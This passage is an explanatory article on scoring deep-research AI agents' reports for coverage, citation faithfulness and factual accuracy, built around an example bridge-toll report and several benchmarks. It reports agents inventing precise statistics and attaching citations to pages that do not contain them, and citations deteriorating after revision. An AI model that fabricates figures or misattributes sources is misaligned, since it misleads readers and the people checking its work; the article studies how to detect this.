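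Checking the flags by hand would fix much of this, and it is practical because there are so few. With 1,000 questions and 13 key points each, a rate of 1.12 percent would produce about 146 flags per system. At the doctors' pace of six minutes per fact, one person could check one system's flags in about 15 hours. The evaluator could then publish the number of confirmed contradictions instead of the raw rate.

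Finding the contradictions that the judge missed takes far more work. In the example with 10,000 key points, it missed ten, so a person would have to read nearly 1,000 unflagged points to find one. Planting contradictions in copies of real reports and counting how many the judge catches takes less work. But planted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the result is best treated as an upper limit.

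## Unsupported claims and unreliable sources

Suppose a new version of the bridge report covers all four key points from pages A and B, but also says that the toll cut asthma admissions on the island by 9 percent. The model made this figure up and cited page A for it. Under KAE, the report still supports 100 percent of the key points and contradicts or omits none. No key point concerns asthma, so the judge never assesses this claim, and adding more invented claims like it wouldn't change the three rates.

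*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert-level reports, criticises KAE for missing invented claims that have no citation. KAE also misses invented claims with citations, like the one about asthma, unless they contradict a key point.

KAE can't detect the report's wrong start date for the toll either, because the key point repeats page B's mistake.

### Checking each claim against its page

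A report-to-source check would catch the asthma figure. In Ning and colleagues' version, a language model extracts the factual claims from the report, along with the web addresses cited for each. Software then retrieves those pages, and a judge decides whether they support the claim. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0.

The extraction step affects the result. "The toll raised £4.13 million and cut asthma admissions by 9 percent" contains two claims, and if a model keeps them together, it may get half credit for a sentence that is half invented. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, because a judge can't check "it fell by 12 percent" without knowing what fell.

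Ning and colleagues calculate two scores:

citation recall = claims with at least one citation / all factual claims

citation precision = sum of the support scores of the cited claims / number of cited claims

The new bridge report makes five claims. If all five have citations, its recall is 100 percent and its precision is 80 percent, because page A contains nothing about asthma. If the agent leaves the asthma figure uncited, precision rises to 100 percent and recall falls to 80 percent. An evaluator who looked only at precision would reward the agent for removing the citation from an invented claim. The drop in recall shows that a citation is missing, but not whether the claim is false.

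Other researchers use different names for these scores, and "citation recall" has two meanings:

| What the score measures | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Share of claims that have a citation | Citation recall (Ning and colleagues); claim attribution (Ben Avraham and colleagues) |
| Share of cited claims that their pages support | Citation precision (Ning and colleagues); citation faithfulness (Ben Avraham and colleagues; *Beyond Single-shot Writing*) |
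| Share of all claims that their cited pages support | Claim groundedness (*Beyond Single-shot Writing*); citation recall (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*) |

Coverage and citation quality can differ greatly within one system. These are Ning and colleagues' results for the five systems that write longer reports, in percent:

| System | KPR | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity deep research | 72.50 | 55.65 | 99.22 |
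| GPT-Researcher | 60.61 | 89.11 | 94.29 |
| GPT-4 search preview | 40.01 | 57.68 | 56.11 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.00 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.92 | 85.86 | 97.78 |

Perplexity's system cites a source for nearly every claim, but its precision is far below that of OpenDeepSearch, which covers less than half as many key points. HuggingFace's system scores near zero because it has no explicit way to cite sources, so its scores aren't evidence that it misreports its sources.

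Given Perplexity's precision, anywhere from none to about 44 percent of its cited claims could be unsupported. If the judge gave no partial credit, about 56 percent had full support and 44 percent had none. At the other extreme, 11 percent could have had full support and the rest partial support.

Some of the low precision comes from pages that the software could not fully retrieve. Ning and colleagues also read some of the commercial systems' reports themselves and found another common cause, which was that the systems often cited a source for a whole section instead of a specific claim. Such citations make it harder for a reader to check a particular figure, but they don't prove that the agent invented anything.

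Citation scores also depend on which pages the search returns. Ning and colleagues ran the same questions with two search tools and compared the scores question by question. Citation faithfulness was the least consistent measure between the two tools, though each system's average changed little. A score for one report is therefore weak evidence about how well the agent usually cites.

### Revising a report can damage its citations

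*Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested whether agents can revise their reports without making them worse. Five agents answered 266 research questions, then revised each report after one of three kinds of feedback: a general instruction to reflect and revise, a request for missing content, or a request to change the format. One of the agents isn't trained to cite sources, so the citation results cover the other four.

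GPT-4.1 mini extracted the claims and labelled each one supported, contradicted or insufficiently evidenced. It judged them against summaries of the cited pages, written by the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, because this cost less than giving it the full pages.

This shortcut could cause errors in both directions. If a summary of page A left out the lorry figure, the judge would find insufficient evidence for a correct claim. If it said the toll reduced traffic when the page said only that it "may" have, an overstated claim would look supported. The researchers checked 60 of the coverage judge's decisions by hand and agreed with at least 95 percent, but that check didn't include the claim labels. Comparisons between drafts are safer than the absolute scores, because the same procedure scored both drafts.

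The table shows citation faithfulness, in percent, on the 101 questions from one of the three datasets. The figures after revision are the first-draft scores plus the published changes.

| Agent | First draft | After "reflect and revise" | After a content request | After a format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 72.5 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 71.1 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 71.7 | 16.1 | 45.0 | 36.1 |
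| DR Tulu | 64.7 | 60.8 | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| OpenAI o4-mini deep research | 63.6 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 |

All four agents' citations became less reliable after every kind of feedback on this dataset. Even a request to change the format, which shouldn't affect the facts, lowered the score of OpenAI's agent by 20 points. The agents usually did what the user asked more than 90 percent of the time.

Most of Perplexity's drop to 16.1 percent comes from missing citations rather than distorted sources. After the instruction to reflect, 68 percent of its reports across the datasets had no citations. The scoring apparently counts such a report as zero, even though the report has no cited pages to misrepresent.

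In the first drafts, cited pages supported a much smaller share of all claims than of cited claims. For OpenAI's agent, they supported 63.6 percent of cited claims but only 28.8 percent of all claims, because more than half of its claims had no citation.

A coverage score can improve while the citations get worse. The researchers had a separate model, Qwen3-30B, make the requested content changes to OpenAI's reports on a smaller set of 75 questions. Coverage rose 5.1 points above the first draft, whereas it had fallen 3.7 points when OpenAI's agent made the changes. But citation faithfulness fell 30.4 points with Qwen, compared with 22.2 with OpenAI's agent, so an evaluator who measured only coverage would have recommended the model that did more damage to the citations.

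### Tracing an error to its origin

A citation score shows that a claim lacks support, but not how the claim got into the report. Many deep-research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. An invented figure could enter at any of these stages.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, from August 2026, describes a way to find the stage. The method first identifies sentences in the final report that need a citation but lack adequate support. For each one, it compares the sentence with everything the orchestrator received and looks for four kinds of error:

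- **Hallucination:** nothing in the agent's input fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the input supports the sentence, but only through material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, and the agent left it out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

If the asthma figure is not in the notes, the orchestrator invented it. If a researcher's note contains the figure and cites page A for it, the orchestrator passed it on correctly, so the method repeats the test on the researcher. It keeps working backward until it finds an error or reaches the original page.

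The researchers applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 questions. In May 2026, these systems held the top three places on DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard. The results are in percent:

| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Final-report errors traced to the orchestrator | Final-report errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7 | 84.7 | 31 |
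| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 52.6 | 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 100 | 95 |

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation errors. MS-Agent, for example, sometimes cited the identification numbers of its own internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it, the same error as in the bridge report. TrajectoryKit still scored close to MS-Agent on overall report quality. It runs on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and the researchers suggest that the strength of the model matters more than how the agents are organised.

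AI-Q's orchestrator caused most of the errors in the final reports, even though it made mistakes in 30.9 percent of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8 percent for the researcher agents. Many of the researchers' mistakes presumably never reached the final reports. The method also makes this result more likely, because it starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error. If a researcher agent invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method would count only the orchestrator's mistake.

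To test the method, people labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. The method matched their final label for 76 percent of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. This agreement is high enough to show where most errors arise, but too low to rely on the method's label for a single sentence.

The diagnosis also led to two repairs for AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from the pages instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Tested separately on 50 questions, each raised the share of supported sentences from about 64.5 to about 70 percent. The standard errors are around four points, so the improvement could be partly luck, but both repairs are easy to make and neither noticeably reduced the overall quality score.

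Tracing needs a full log of what each agent read and wrote. Developers have this for their own systems, but an outside evaluator of a commercial system usually doesn't. With the log, the method can check the text that the agents retrieved without opening the pages again.

### When the cited page is wrong

None of these checks would correct the toll's start date, because page B does give May 2021. Ben Avraham and colleagues created errors of this kind by replacing true claims with false ones. They used 15 pairs, each with a true and a false claim on the same topic, and every claim had a citation to a page that supported it.

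One true claim was that modern cars using synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between oil changes. The false version was the old rule of thumb that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles. In another pair, the true claim was that less than 1 percent of cryptocurrency transactions involve illegal activity, while the false one used a 2019 study's figure of about 46 percent for bitcoin.

DeepResearch Bench's citation score stayed at about 100 percent, even when every claim was false. The factuality score in DREAM, the researchers' own framework, fell almost proportionally as the share of false claims rose. Like DeepResearch Bench, KAE would presumably have missed the false claims, because its key points would have come from the misleading pages.

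DREAM checks factuality against new web searches and ignores the report's citations. A language model selects the 30 most important claims and writes neutral search queries for each. For a claim that inflation fell to 2 percent, it would search for "current inflation rate", because a search for the claimed figure would tend to return pages that repeat it. The model then collects passages that support the claim and passages that oppose it, and a judge labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is:

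factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

The formula leaves out unverifiable claims. If no web page mentions asthma admissions and the toll, the invented figure would probably be unverifiable and wouldn't change the score. The check can therefore miss a false claim because the model made it up.

The experiment clearly shows that a citation score can't detect a false source, which follows from how such scores work. It is weaker evidence that DREAM detects false claims reliably, because Ben Avraham and colleagues tested their own method on a small set they wrote to expose this weakness in citation scores. Many of the false claims are also famous myths, such as that the Moon landings were staged or that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Plenty of web pages correct these myths, and the judge has probably seen many of those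 pages in training. A wrong date in a local newspaper would be much harder to catch.

A few of the "false" claims are also debatable, such as one that electric cars "may" increase emissions because mining and refining battery materials uses so much energy. The researchers gave the claims directly to the checker, so the experiment didn't test whether the checker can find the important claims in a long report.

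### Pages that have gone out of date

Some sources were right when they were written but are wrong now. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as who leads the Catholic Church and whether TikTok is legal in the United States. An agent wrote three reports on each question. It could use information published up to December 2025 for one report, up to the start of January 2025 for another, and up to the start of January 2024 for the third.

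DREAM builds a new list of key points for each question by searching the web, then asks whether the report contains each one. The researchers compared it with two scores from DeepResearch Bench, which also writes criteria for each question but doesn't look up current facts:

| Information available to the agent | DREAM's key-point list | DeepResearch Bench, comprehensiveness | DeepResearch Bench, insight |
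|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | 79.35 | 50.02 | 50.54 |
| Up to January 2025 | 44.80 | 50.04 | 48.78 |
| Up to January 2024 | 22.34 | 44.81 | 41.68 |

The year-old information scored as well as the current information for comprehensiveness. On the TikTok question, this is because DeepResearch Bench's criteria require the deadline for TikTok's owner to sell its US business but don't specify the date, so a report with the original deadline of January 2025 could meet that requirement. DREAM's list requires the report to give the deadline as 23 January 2026.

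The large drop in DREAM's score is partly a result of the test's design, since an agent without access to pages from 2025 can hardly report what happened that year. The drop is still useful evidence that the score responds when a report lacks recent information. But on protein-structure prediction and the supply of GLP-1 drugs, the reports with year-old information scored higher than the current ones.

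A fresh list would also have prevented much of the trouble in the used-car example, where the key points came from 2021 and the report from 2025. But fresh lists go out of date quickly. To satisfy one item on the TikTok list, a report must state that about a month remains before the deadline, which would be wrong two weeks later. The evaluator has to build a new list each time, so scores from different months are hard to compare.

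The list also doesn't show which sentence is outdated. A report that gives an old deadline loses a mark for omitting the new one, just as a report that gives no deadline does.

### Checking claims that have no citation

Many uncited claims have a source that the report cited a few sentences earlier. Suppose the report cites page B for the residents' exemption and then adds, without a citation, "This also applies to their second cars." A simple citation check would skip the second sentence or count it as unsupported.

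Han and colleagues use a language model to find the earlier sentences on which a claim depends. The claim then takes over their citations:

pages to check = the claim's own citations + the citations of the earlier sentences it depends on

The judge reads page B and finds that it mentions an exemption but not second cars. This is useful in long reports, where the supporting citation may be in an earlier section.

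The method doesn't search beyond the report's citations. If the asthma figure had no citation and didn't depend on any earlier sentence, the software would group it with claims that have no identifiable support and leave it out of the factual check. The figure might still lower a separate score for how much evidence the report provides. This sorting is the weakest step that Han and colleagues measured, with F1 scores of about 65 to 69 percent for claim type, so some claims that need checking probably end up in the wrong group.

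The support judgements were more accurate. GPT-5 mini reached an F1 score of 91.6 percent when it judged 20 claims at a time, which cost $3.46 per 1,000 claims. Judging claims one at a time cost $12.84 per 1,000 and gave a lower score of 87.3 percent. Selecting only the relevant passages from each page gave the same 87.3 percent but cost $0.95. The full DEER evaluation, including its ratings of writing and analysis, costs about $0.50 to $1.00 per report.

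### Searching for the truth of every statement

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks both cited and uncited statements. Its software divides the report into parts and picks out statements about things such as numbers, events, dates, places and people. A fact-checking agent then searches the web for evidence and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The score is the share of all statements labelled right, so an unknown statement lowers it as much as a wrong one.

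This difference from DREAM's formula can change a report's score substantially. Suppose searches confirm three of the bridge report's five claims, show that the start date is wrong, and find nothing on the asthma claim. DREAM would give the report 75 percent and DeepResearchEval would give it 60 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested nine commercial systems on 100 tasks each, using reports from August to November 2025. The table shows five of them, with percentages calculated from the average number of statements per report. The last column leaves out the unknown statements, roughly as DREAM would.

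| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right, leaving out unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82% | 4% | 14% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 77% | 5% | 19% | 94% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76% | 6% | 18% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 61% | 11% | 29% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 61 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 80% |

Whether 59 or 80 percent is the fairer score for Perplexity depends on what the unknown statements are. Some are probably invented. Others may be true but come from a page that the agent couldn't find or open. Counting them all as failures would penalize a report for using good but obscure sources, but leaving them out would let invented statements go unpenalized.

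Good coverage didn't guarantee accuracy in these results. Perplexity had the highest KPR in Ning and colleagues' test but the lowest share of correct statements here, though the two tests used different questions and perhaps different versions of the system. Manus was the most accurate of the nine systems but had the second-lowest score for overall quality.

The fact-checking agent also makes mistakes. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the agent agreed with them on 73 percent when Wang and colleagues counted "wrong" and "unknown" as the same answer. That isn't impressive, because a checker that labelled every statement "right" might have agreed with the experts almost as often. The agent labelled about 70 percent of statements "right" across all nine systems, and the experts' sample may have had a similar mix.

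The experts weren't always correct either. One expert, with help from GPT-5.2, reviewed 20 of the disagreements and decided the agent was right in 14. This suggests the agent's accuracy is above 73 percent. But GPT-5.2 and the fact-checking model, GPT-5 mini, come from the same developer and may share some errors. The review also didn't include cases where the agent and the experts had agreed.

Checking this thoroughly takes a lot of work. The 900 reports contained about 50,000 statements, and the agent could take up to 30 turns of searching and reading to reach its verdicts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the work involved makes the method hard to use on a large scale.

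### Scoring the reliability of sources

Rating the websites that a report cites takes much less computation. In DREAM, a language model scores each site's reputation from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The report's score is the average across the sites it cites. The model doesn't have to open any pages, and it rates each site only once per report.

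A site's reputation is only a rough guide to whether a particular page is right. In Ben Avraham and colleagues' set of claims, the source for the false claim that cracking knuckles can lead to arthritis was a page on the US National Institutes of Health website. The sources for some of the true claims were commercial sites, including those of a car-pricing company and a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. On this scale, the report would have scored higher for the false medical claim than for the true one about oil changes.

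The average also does not reflect how much the report relies on each site. A report could take its main conclusion from an anonymous blog and improve its score by citing five government pages for background. Source ratings are more useful for deciding which claims to check first than as evidence that a claim is true or false.

The table compares what each method would do with the errors in the bridge report.

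| Check | Invented figure with a citation | Invented figure without a citation | Date copied from a wrong page | Work per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key points from the cited pages | Missed | Missed | Missed | One judgement per key point |
| Citation precision and recall | Caught by precision | Shown only as a missing citation | Missed | One judgement per cited claim |
| Recovered citations (Han and colleagues) | Caught | Caught if it depends on an earlier cited sentence | Missed | $0.50 to $1.00 for the full evaluation |
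| Fresh searches (Ben Avraham and colleagues) | Caught only if a search contradicts it | Caught only if a search contradicts it | Caught if a search finds the right date | Several searches for each of 30 claims |
| Fact-checking agent (Wang and colleagues) | Counted as wrong or unknown | Counted as wrong or unknown | Caught if a search finds the right date | Searches for every statement that can be checked |
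| Source ratings | Missed | Missed | Perhaps a low rating for the newspaper | One judgement per website |

"Caught" here means that the method can detect the error if the judge decides correctly. Citation precision, for example, depends on a model correctly judging that page A contains nothing about asthma.

### Why faithfulness still needs its own score

A developer can't tell from a single truth score what to repair. The wrong start date and the invented asthma figure would both count as false statements, but they have different causes. The agent reported the date accurately from page B, which was wrong, so better searching or a second source could correct it. The agent invented the asthma figure while writing the report, and better sources would not have prevented that.

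Checking both faithfulness and truth separates these cases:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited page supports it** | Nothing to repair | The source is wrong, so the agent should find a better one |
| **The cited page does not support it** | The citation is wrong or missing | The agent invented or distorted the claim |

In Ben Avraham and colleagues' results for three open-source agents, LangChain's agent had the highest citation score, 15.9 out of 100, but the lowest factuality score, 44.6. The Smolagents system scored only 4.8 for citations but 58.2 for factuality. The researchers found that LangChain's citations often failed to support its claims, while Smolagents rarely cited sources at all. The factuality scores alone would not have revealed either problem.

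Faithfulness is also easier to check than accuracy. A person can compare a sentence with page B in a few minutes, but may need the council's records to establish when the toll began. Even a fact-checking agent only compares the claim with other web pages, so if most of them copied the newspaper's mistake, the agent will probably label May 2021 as correct.

Choosing sources is part of an agent's job, though, so relying on bad pages is still a failure even when the report gets a high faithfulness score. Someone who follows the 3,000-mile advice will pay for unnecessary oil changes, even if the report repeated it accurately.
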